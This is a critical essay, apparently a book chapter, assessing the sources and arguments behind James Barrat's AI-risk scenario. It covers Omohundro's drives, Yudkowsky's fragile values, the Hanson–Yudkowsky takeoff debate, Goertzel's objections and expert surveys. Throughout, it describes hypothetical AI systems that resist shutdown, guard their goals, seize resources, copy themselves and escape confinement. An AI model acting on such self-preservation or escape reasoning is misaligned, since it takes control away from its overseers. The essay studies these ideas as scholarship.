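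Omohundro then turned to economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A theorem in microeconomics holds that an agent can avoid all such traps only by acting as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that a rival is already exploiting. A machine able to inspect its own design would look for all of them, if the search took few enough resources, and would end up close to the perfectly rational agent described in economics textbooks.

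The robot will also guard its goal, because it would play less chess if it stopped caring about chess. It will resist being switched off for the same reason. It will gather matter, energy, space and time, since more of these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, added that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about self-protection, though adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

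The logic is hard to fault given the definition, but it is less clear which machines meet it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose among chess moves, and nothing in its program represented the power switch. Only a system that can predict being switched off, and whose goal extends beyond the current game, has Omohundro's reason to prevent it. He allowed for this by limiting his claim to sufficiently advanced systems, but someone still has to judge how close any real design is to being one.

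Barrat summarizes the drives well in a single paragraph. He describes a machine that seeks energy and resources, tries to improve itself, and above all tries to avoid being turned off, since that would make its goal impossible to fulfil. He keeps the essential point that survival is only a means to the goal.

Barrat's opening chapter leaves out Omohundro's qualifications, though he returns to the subject at length in a later chapter, "Four Basic Drives". Omohundro wrote that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he ended by discussing how to design systems that turn out well. He also listed three odd cases in which a system would want to change its own goals, such as acquiring a taste for revenge and advertising it to deter an enemy. But Omohundro could be just as blunt as Barrat. In the talk he called it "a hopeless task" to try to stop such systems from improving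 themselves, and he compared the chess robot to a human sociopath. He seems to have thought that designers could steer self-improvement but not prevent it, a distinction that a hurried reader could easily miss.

Barrat also writes that the machine will pursue its goals "once it is self-aware", a condition Omohundro's argument does not require. Barrat later explains that he means only that the machine knows its own skills and weaknesses. Most people take self-awareness to mean more than that, and some readers must have concluded that the danger starts when a machine becomes conscious. Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to protect its power supply even if it were not conscious.

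### Friendly AI and fragile values

Omohundro's argument applies to nearly any goal, so a natural response is to choose the goal well. Yudkowsky had spent years studying what that would require.

In November 2008 Yudkowsky corrected Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, for seeming to call any competitor that comes to dominate the rest "unfriendly". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe a machine's terminal values (the goals it pursues for their own sake) and its final behaviour. In his sense of the word, a single mind more powerful than everything else on Earth could still be Friendly, provided it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do.

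In his January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky explained why he thought such a machine would be so hard to build. Human values have many parts, and he argued that leaving out just one could ruin the result. His example was boredom, which a programmer listing human ideals would probably leave out. A machine with nearly every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

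Like Yudkowsky, Barrat insists that developers should settle a superintelligence's disposition toward humans before anything else, and he sees that a finished machine would have little reason to let anyone rewrite its goals. But the makers of the Busy Child simply neglected friendliness because the machine had seemed harmless. Careful readers could conclude that a more conscientious team would have made the machine friendly, although in Yudkowsky's view such a team would not have known how.

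Barrat does mention boredom in the chapter, writing that the machine will never be bored because "Boredom is one of our traits, not its", but he infers only that it will keep working on its escape. He comes closer to the argument about fragile values when he discusses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the science fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people. He points out that words like "injure" and "orders" are too vague to program. That is a real difficulty, but programmers would notice it when they tried to write the code, whereas they might not notice a missing value until the machine was running the world.

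Barrat never tells readers what the Busy Child was built to do. He can leave this out because Omohundro's drives do not depend on the goal, but as a result readers never see a well-meant instruction go wrong. Barrat does keep Yudkowsky's point that an AI can harm people without malice. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI need neither hate nor love people, who are made of atoms it could use for something else. Barrat's machine likewise "does not have to hate us" before it finds another use for our molecules.

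### Bostrom's warning about humanlike machines

Barrat quotes Bostrom's 2003 essay exactly but paraphrases the next passage inaccurately. Bostrom wrote that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. He noted that people are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no desire to revolt or free itself. It could also have making paperclips as its only goal, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

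In the same paragraph as the words "Bostrom says", Barrat writes that superintelligence "will seek self-determination and freedom from humans". This is close to the opposite of what Bostrom wrote, because a wish for freedom is the sort of motive he warned readers not to assume. Barrat also changes "need not" to "won't", which turns a warning about how little we can assume into a prediction.

Omohundro was probably Barrat's source for the idea that machines would want freedom. Omohundro's chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself, and his reasoning makes the idea defensible, because escape helps with almost any goal. This is different from claiming that machines would long for freedom as people do, in which case nobody could make one content to serve. If a machine wants freedom only because it helps with something else, a designer might be able to choose a goal that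 freedom doesn't help with, and that possibility was the point of Yudkowsky's research.

The story relies heavily on human comparisons. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice, and to think about what they would promise the mice in return for their freedom. He later admits that this is anthropomorphic thinking and puts people at a "huge disadvantage". The comparison works because anyone can imagine outwitting mice, even though few people can reason about a utility function. But it also teaches readers to think anthropomorphically, a habit Barrat spends the following pages asking them to drop.

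### The arithmetic of the Busy Child

None of these four authors supplied Barrat's numbers, as far as their own texts show, but the numbers are consistent with each other. A quantity that grows by 3% at every step has multiplied a thousandfold after 234 steps (1.03^234 ≈ 1,009). If the Busy Child's intelligence grows that much in two days, starting from human level, each rewrite takes a little over 12 minutes, which matches Barrat's description of "just minutes".

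Barrat's numbers are harder to interpret. The Busy Child measures its intelligence with IQ tests, but an IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, and "a thousand times more intelligent than any human" has no meaning on that scale. Barrat also gives the computer about twice the speed of a human brain. In 2008, Yudkowsky had dismissed calculations of that kind as bogus and guessed that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind of human ability.

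Barrat's scenario also assumes that every rewrite adds the same 3%, so the machine finds its two-hundredth improvement as easily as its first. Economists would call this constant returns.

Suppose instead that each gain is 1% smaller than the one before, so that the rewrites add 3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94% and so on. The first ten rewrites would show little difference, but after two days the machine is only about 15 times as intelligent as a human. It never reaches 20 times, however long it runs, because the gains shrink too fast. If each gain is 1% larger than the last, the machine passes 1,000 times human level after little more than a day and reaches roughly 150 billion times human level by the end of the second day.

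Diminishing returns don't necessarily impose a ceiling, though. If each doubling of the machine's intelligence made it improve only 41% faster, rather than twice as fast, as in Barrat's version, it would need about 2,040 rewrites to become a thousand times more intelligent. At 12 minutes each, those would take two and a half weeks, which is still very fast. The two-day timetable assumes constant returns, but the eventual outcome depends on how the returns diminish and how long each rewrite takes.

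### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The best argument on this question took place inside the AI-risk circle. Hanson, an economist, was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and MIRI published the whole exchange as a book in 2013. Before then, anyone following Yudkowsky's work could have read the posts online for free. Barrat doesn't mention Hanson in either of the two chapters published as extracts.

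Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks an investor for millions. It plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to believe such a plan. He argued that tools have always helped improve other tools, and that the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy for long.

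Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. If a small group with a head start could ever get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay by a reader who had followed the debate, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial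 Revolution.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved the brains of the people using them. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would, for the first time in history, improve the mind making the improvements. He compared the difference to two ways of investing in a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same $10 every year, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth.

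Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that returns do not diminish on the way up to human intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and they did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power. Blind natural selection, at constant strength, had produced steady or accelerating progress in brains. Those brains had then produced exponential progress in knowledge while staying much the same themselves. If the results of that process started improving the process itself, he thought, progress would either fizzle out or explode. Only an exact and improbable law of diminishing returns would let it continue at a pace people would find comfortable.

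Some programs had improved themselves a little and then stopped. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it gains perhaps 50% in speed once and then nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky attributed these failures to the programs' weakness and argued that a system clever enough to find large improvements would keep finding them.

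Both men argued by analogy, and neither analogy covers a machine that improves itself beyond human intelligence. Hanson's examples are real and numerous, but none involves a tool that redesigns its own intelligence. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution stops at the human level, which is where the Busy Child's two days begin. He conceded that deliberate improvement might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. That seems a rather large loophole, because an engineer who can see the easy improvements will presumably make those first.

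Yudkowsky was more cautious than Barrat about numbers. He wrote that equations like the one for compound interest could not really describe a self-improving AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 posts, he doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because there would be too many jumps and bottlenecks. A reader objected that someone who could not calculate the course could not justify calling a gradual one unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems, like predicting exactly where an asteroid will go and estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is reasonable, but estimating the gap still requires some idea of how returns behave.

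In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky observed that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally, and he identified the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. Barrat's book, published the same year, describes a machine that reliably gains 3% with each rewrite. Yudkowsky, who was Barrat's most important source, treated the size of such gains as an open research question.

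Economists and philosophers have since expressed the disagreement in equations. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common formula in which a system's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = k·A^r. The constant k sets the pace. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of progress and growth is exponential, as it is for the Busy Child. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, the formula gives infinite capability at a definite date, so it must stop describing reality before then.

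In one model that Ord discusses, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Hanson worries, in effect, that β is large, while Yudkowsky is confident that it is small. Barrat's steady 3% requires λ and β to be exactly equal, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Ord also shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless each round of improvement takes less time than the last. The Busy Child's rounds keep taking about 12 minutes, so its explosion is moderate by the standards of this literature.

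Empirical work has not settled the matter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, cautions that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, because computing power may run short and each new version may be harder to check. Barrat's assumption was therefore reasonable to explore, but he was wrong to build it into a story without telling readers that it was an assumption, or that anyone had disputed it.

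### The replicators

Barrat's ending relies on an older calculation. The escaped machine builds nano assemblers, hypothetical devices smaller than a cell that build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Their number doubles with each round of copying. Barrat writes that if each copy takes a minute and a half, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, and near the end of two days they would outweigh the Earth.

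These figures are inconsistent. Reaching 68 billion devices takes about 36 doublings (2^36 is about 68.7 billion), which over ten hours means one doubling every 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If the devices doubled every 90 seconds, they would reach 68 billion in 54 minutes. After ten hours they would have doubled 400 times, and the total would be a 121-digit number, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

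The figures almost certainly come from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology. Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, which he rounded to "a bit over fifteen minutes", and after ten hours there are "over 68 billion". He added that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. It also contains a second version of the calculation, which gives just under 15 minutes a copy and trillions of copies in little more than ten hours, and whose arithmetic is also correct. Either Barrat or a writer he was following apparently changed 15 minutes to 1.5.

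The error shows that Barrat copied the figure of 68 billion instead of working it out, and that nobody recalculated it before the chapter was published. He checked what he could by asking people, as he did with the AI-Box Experiment, but a quick calculation would have caught this error. It doesn't weaken his conclusion, because faster replicators would destroy the Earth sooner, and it doesn't affect whether such devices are possible.

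More importantly, Barrat also left out Drexler's physical conditions. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals that supplies its materials and energy, and he noted that the chemicals would run out long before the replicators outweighed anything large. Barrat's replicators can consume the whole planet, but he does not explain how they would get suitable material and power from ordinary rock. He does say that their waste heat would burn up the biosphere. Robert Freitas, who coined the word "ecophagy" that Barrat uses for replicators consuming the biosphere, had treated heat partly as a safeguard, because fast replicators would run hot enough for the authorities to detect them.

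Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this step too. Yudkowsky thought a clever AI could order a few custom proteins by post and build up from there, because living cells already contain general-purpose molecular factories. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a "week-old box" would know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Barrat presents only Yudkowsky's side and doesn't mention the disagreement.

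### Which dangers stood out

The book combined these ideas into a very specific disaster, in which one program improves itself in secret, escapes from one building and kills everyone with nanotechnology. Each part came from an author who had argued for it at length, and the combination made a gripping first chapter.

Barrat also mentions other dangers. He brings up armed drones and counts 56 countries that had battlefield robots or were developing them. He allows that there might suddenly be thousands of superintelligences instead of one, and his mice have a rival nation of cats that is probably building its own. In the chapter on Good, he quotes Good's 1962 prediction that intelligent machines would cause unemployment, and overpopulation once they had eliminated disease. But he gives each of these possibilities only a few sentences before returning to the AI in the box.

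Coverage of the slower dangers suffered most from this. Companies could sell increasingly capable systems, and people could hand over one decision after another because the systems are good at making them, without any AI escaping and with little need for nanotechnology. A government could likewise use an obedient AI against its own citizens. Barrat touches on such misuse when he writes that whoever controls superintelligence controls the world, then moves on to whether anyone could control it at all. He also pays little attention to a machine that picks up its goals from training data, so that its makers cannot simply read those goals in the code.

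The choice of disaster also affects who could prevent it. In Hanson's gradual version, rivals copy each other's advances, secrets leak, and courts and legislatures have years to respond. In the Busy Child scenario, the outcome depends on what a few programmers did before the AI first rewrote its own code. Barrat strongly objected to leaving the outcome to so few people, but his two-day timetable left no one else time to act.

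## Sources who disagreed with the book's thesis

Several of the people Barrat consulted did not think advanced AI would probably end humanity. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, had publicly explained why while Barrat was working on the book. He suspected that such machines were humanity's best hope of surviving the century.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008, the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, gave OpenCog its first funding, and Goertzel became the institute's director of research. He gave up the title after the institute dropped OpenCog, since he was directing nothing else there, but stayed on as an adviser. When he described his project on his blog in 2010, people influenced by the institute posted many warnings in the comments. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

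In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) called the view behind these comments the "Scary Idea", which holds that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could, and disputed only that it was likely to.

He complained that he had never seen the argument written down in one place, so he put it together from conversations and blog posts. Its first premise is that most possible minds would be indifferent to people. The second is that human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into something that ignored them. The third is that once an AGI is clever enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it. The conclusion is that an AGI that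 was not provably friendly at the start will very probably end up not respecting humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he accepted few of them. He found the claim about possible minds plausible but doubted that human values were fragile, because they had changed greatly over history and already varied widely. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no firm opinion on how a takeoff from an apparently friendly machine would end.

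His point about values is the weakest of these. Yudkowsky's example was a machine that never gets bored. Human societies have disagreed about almost everything, but their members all get bored, so we can learn little about such a machine from the history of their disagreements.

Goertzel was more persuasive about the limits of mathematical proof. A proof applies to a real machine only if the proof's assumptions about physics and the machine's surroundings are true, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise goal that a proof could refer to. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its goals as it improved itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

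He proposed to make early AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. People could then decide what to do next, which might include pausing. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early systems than about a hard takeoff. He also thought delay harmed people, because advanced AI could cure diseases, and said that people who held it back were killing his grandmother.

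The plan works only if the artificial toddlers stay toddlers long enough to be studied. Goertzel saw this and acknowledged that someone who believed the Scary Idea would find the plan far too dangerous. Much of his disagreement with the institute was therefore about the speed of takeoff, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated without reaching agreement.

### The Singularity Institute's reply

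Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing between January and March 2012. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of the institute, a guest lecturer, told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human design, then raise it carefully among people. By his account, Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was at least not zero.

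Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar and others over many years. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser granted most of this request. He said publicly that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

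Muehlhauser directed the organisation that had supplied much of the book's argument, so it was remarkable for him to admit that the argument still needed to be written. He did so when Barrat was probably well into his manuscript. Muehlhauser had not changed his mind, and an informal argument can be correct, but the evidence was closer to supporting a strong suspicion than an established result.

A reader of the dialogue on *LessWrong* found the complaint strange because the argument was simple. In the reader's view, a hard takeoff makes the AI all-powerful and its goals permanent, so the results will be horrible unless those goals include every value that matters to people. The argument is clear, but it assumes a hard takeoff, which Goertzel thought nobody could confidently predict.

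Goertzel's own arguments also had gaps. He and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose only goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel considered this a stupid goal, "out of sync with the Cosmos", and doubted that a highly intelligent system would keep it. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would have no reason to change it. Goertzel then made a better argument. He said that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so any real system will do much of its thinking in other ways, and its goals may drift as a result. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite view.

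He also said he thought precognition and other psychic phenomena were probably real, which hurt his credibility with this audience. One reader asked whether it was reasonable to believe a little less in intelligence explosions because Goertzel believed in both. Another reader made the more useful suggestion that the two sides were imagining different machines, with people on *LessWrong* picturing a program carrying out a formula and Goertzel something about half like a person.

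### The dispute over drives and goals

Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's argument for basic AI drives, which Barrat relied on most to explain his machine's motives. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the argument came from evolution and would hold only if many separate AIs competed for resources. He expected something more like a network of partly merged minds.

This reply is not quite fair to Omohundro, because his chess robot has reason to protect its power supply even if it is the only robot in the world. Goertzel's remarks about goals that drift offer a stronger reply. Omohundro's robot guards its goal because it plans everything around that goal, and a system less strictly organized around a goal might not guard it.

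Goertzel (2015) made the same case against Bostrom in a long article on his book, which broke the position Bostrom shared with Yudkowsky into six claims. Goertzel largely accepted that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that people will find its course very hard to predict, and that its original goals will probably not last. He partly accepted that its eventual goals would have little to do with human values. He mostly rejected the last claim, that this would quite likely mean the end of the human race.

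Goertzel accused Bostrom of moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. Goertzel answered that, in principle, a person's head could also spontaneously turn into a three-headed robot chicken devoted to Chairman Mao. Bostrom also argued that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would seek things like resources and self-preservation. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%, and said nobody knew enough to choose. His own estimate was also imprecise: he wrote that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high".

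By Goertzel's account, Bostrom had changed sides. The 2010 essay listed him, with Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil, among the well-informed thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later Goertzel wrote that Bostrom had presented the same idea more rigorously than anyone at the institute, and that Yudkowsky had already voiced all the book's big ideas. Either Bostrom had become more worried or Goertzel had misjudged him in 2010. Bostrom's earlier writing had urged caution, but someone can urge caution without thinking disaster is likely.

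### Kurzweil and Brooks

Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, was hopeful for a different reason. Goertzel reports that when people pressed Kurzweil about what this would mean, he would say that it was not "us versus them", because the technology would become part of us and people would themselves become superintelligences. Rodney Brooks had made a similar argument in *Flesh and Machines* (2002), saying that people need not fear robots taking over because they would be building the same technology into their own bodies.

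Merging with machines is an answer to Barrat only if people have time to do it. The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates might be enough, but the two days the Busy Child takes plainly would not. Goertzel expected a much shorter gap than Kurzweil did, so he could not rely on merging as much and put more trust in how people would raise the first machines. Both men were more optimistic than Barrat, but they disagreed about how things would go well.

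### The AGI-11 survey

After the fourth AGI conference, in 2011, Barrat and Goertzel emailed the participants two questions, which gave Barrat a chance to count the optimists. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey*, a summary for the research group AI Impacts, that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied.

Respondents first chose when they expected AGI, by their own definition, to arrive: before 2030, 2030 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, after 2100, or never. Nearly half chose before 2030, and nearly 90% expected it before 2100. They then marked as true or false the statement that AGI would be a net positive event for humankind. About 85%, or roughly 51 people, marked it true.

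The predicted dates supported Barrat's argument. If half the specialists expected AGI within 19 years, the danger would affect people already alive, and there was little time to prevent it. But the same specialists overwhelmingly rejected the idea that AGI would turn out badly. A writer who cited their dates as expert opinion would have to explain why he gave less weight to their judgement of the outcome.

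One partial explanation is that people who build a technology may know how fast the work is going without having thought much about its effects on society. They also have an obvious motive for thinking that their work will do good, but the same motive would make them expect to succeed soon. An earlier survey had this problem too. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) questioned 21 people at the 2009 conference, most of them active in AI research. The median participant gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warned that such people were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

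The true-or-false question was also too crude. Someone who thought AGI had an 80% chance of curing every disease and a 20% chance of killing everyone might well call it a net positive, and so would someone who saw no danger. Many of those who replied in 2011 complained about the choice of answers. The 2009 survey was better because respondents estimated how probable a very bad outcome was if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. It found no consensus. The 2011 result counts against the claim that AGI will probably be a disaster, but it shows almost nothing about how many respondents saw a serious risk of one.

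### The Müller–Bostrom poll

A better poll was under way as Barrat finished the book, but it came too late for him to use. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the answers of four groups they had questioned between November 2012 and the following spring. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other the joint AGI meeting in Oxford. The others were the members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

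The questionnaire avoided terms like "AGI" and "singularity", which might have put people off. Respondents estimated when machines might be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how soon afterwards machines might greatly surpass every human in most professions. They also divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. In the table, the dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the outcomes are averages. "Good" and "bad" each combine two of the five answers, and "bad" includes catastrophe.

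| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of that | Within 30 years | Good | Bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 61% | 19% | 6% |
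| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 52% | 31% | 18% |

The groups differed surprisingly little on dates, with the AGI community's estimate about ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI group thought superintelligence was nearly certain to follow within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance. The AGI group also considered existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did.

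Given that last figure, the 85% from AGI-11 probably didn't mean that AGI researchers felt safe. The AGI participants in Oxford thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, so most of them could presumably have called AGI a net positive while putting the chance of catastrophe at nearly one in four. They were not the same people as in 2011, though, and the Oxford meeting may have drawn a more worried crowd because it included two days on AGI's dangers.

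No group thought a very fast takeoff likely. Even the AGI participants gave only a 15% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. In Barrat's opening story, the Busy Child becomes superintelligent in two days, which most people in the community best represented among his sources considered improbable.

The overall figures also depend on who answered. Two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose members knew the organisers and were far more likely to reply. Their answers raised the average estimated chance of catastrophe to 18%, while the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. Answers about methods also differed by group. In the AGI group, 46% thought that copying a human brain in software might contribute the most to human-level AI, but none of the most-cited authors who replied thought so.

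Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the subject silly had not answered their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer it, calling it biased. He told them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". They pressed 28 others who had not answered and got three more replies. These gave no sign that those who stayed silent expected later dates, but three replies are far too few to settle the question. The figures for the most-cited authors come from 29 people, and the 71 who did not reply may have been more dismissive.

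### How the book treats disagreement

Barrat gives the optimists space, especially Kurzweil, but he does not always present their best arguments. In the opening chapter he reports that some scientists he asked about the danger answered with Asimov's three laws of robotics. He does not name these scientists, and he easily shows that the laws would not work. Asimov himself based many of his plots on ways they could go wrong.

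Some scientists may have said this, and if they meant it, the public ought to know. But without names, nobody can ask them whether they were serious or just said the first thing that came to mind when a filmmaker brought up human extinction. It is also about the weakest reply anyone could give. Goertzel's essay had been online since 2010, and its proposal to build weak systems and study them is much harder to dismiss than three rules from a short story.

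The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in February 2014, wrote that Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why people who claimed to be AI experts disagreed. He thought Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly about the argument. McCluskey agreed that most critics neglected some step of the argument, but in his experience they had often already considered and rejected another step. For example, an engineer who is convinced that takeoff will last decades has little need to decide whether an AI on an isolated computer could persuade people to release it.

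McCluskey thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and he thought Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He was also disappointed that Barrat's historical comparisons were all of Europeans meeting Native Americans. He suggested adding Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, or the ancient merger that put mitochondria, once separate organisms, inside our cells.

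Peter Norvig denied that Google had an AGI project, but Barrat concluded that it must have one because the company plainly thought something like AGI desirable. McCluskey pointed out that a company can want something without believing it knows how to make it. Reporters are right to be suspicious of corporate denials, but Barrat needed evidence of a project, and Google's ambition didn't provide it.

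Barrat attributed the optimism around him to a general bias. In a 2013 interview, he and Danaylov discussed "the positive bias in the singularity community". Barrat had a point, since many people in that community hoped that AI would save them from dying. But while bias might lead someone to hold a belief too easily, Goertzel's belief that takeoff would be gradual could still be correct, and Barrat would have had to answer it on its merits.

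Seth Baum reviewed the book more favorably in *Scientific American*, saying it presented the case both for and against. He had surveyed AGI researchers with Goertzel and knew the opposing views well, so his opinion deserves some weight. It is compatible with McCluskey's, because readers learn that Kurzweil and others expected a good outcome but much less about which step of the argument each of them rejected. Readers would need to know that to judge who was right.

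McCluskey also asked why Barrat wrote as if readers had to be convinced that they were almost certainly doomed unless the first AGI was perfectly designed. He wondered whether someone who gave that AGI only a 1% chance of conquering the world should worry too. The most-cited authors in the Müller–Bostrom poll were mostly hopeful but still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average. Barrat could have used estimates like theirs to make a strong case for concern without asking anyone to believe in a two-day takeoff.

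## Deep learning researchers: who was absent, and could they have been reached?

Barrat expected artificial neural networks to play a big part in AGI. In his chapter on I. J. Good, he called them a heavyweight of AI and listed their uses, including speech and handwriting recognition, credit approval and robot control. He also thought they were dangerous, because nobody understood what went on inside them. But he illustrated the subject with an inventor, a start-up founder and a brain modeller, none of whom belonged to the group whose methods were about to dominate the field.

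### How the book explains neural networks

Barrat begins with the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at once. He then discusses Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 and skips almost straight to the present.

This account skips backpropagation, the method that made deep learning possible, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986. Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whether or not the network's answer is right. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error in the answer and calculates how much each weight contributed to it, so that a program can correct all the weights together. Readers of the chapter learn that networks train on huge amounts of data, but not how the data changes them.

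Barrat is better on what he calls "black box" systems. He writes that people can see a network's inputs and understand its outputs, but nobody understands what happens in between. He concludes that no one can ever predict the outputs, and that such systems can therefore never be "truly and verifiably" safe.

Barrat was right that nobody could explain how a neural network reaches its answers. The Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had about 60 million weights. Anyone with a copy could read them all, but nobody could have worked out from them why the network called one animal a leopard and another a cheetah. Barrat misplaces the mystery slightly by counting the weights among the inputs, when they are the uninterpretable part between input and output. He also goes too far in calling the output unpredictable. A trained network of this kind always gives the same answer for the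 same picture, but its makers cannot guarantee how it will treat a picture they have never tried. This narrower claim is still a good reason to worry about putting such a system in charge of anything important.

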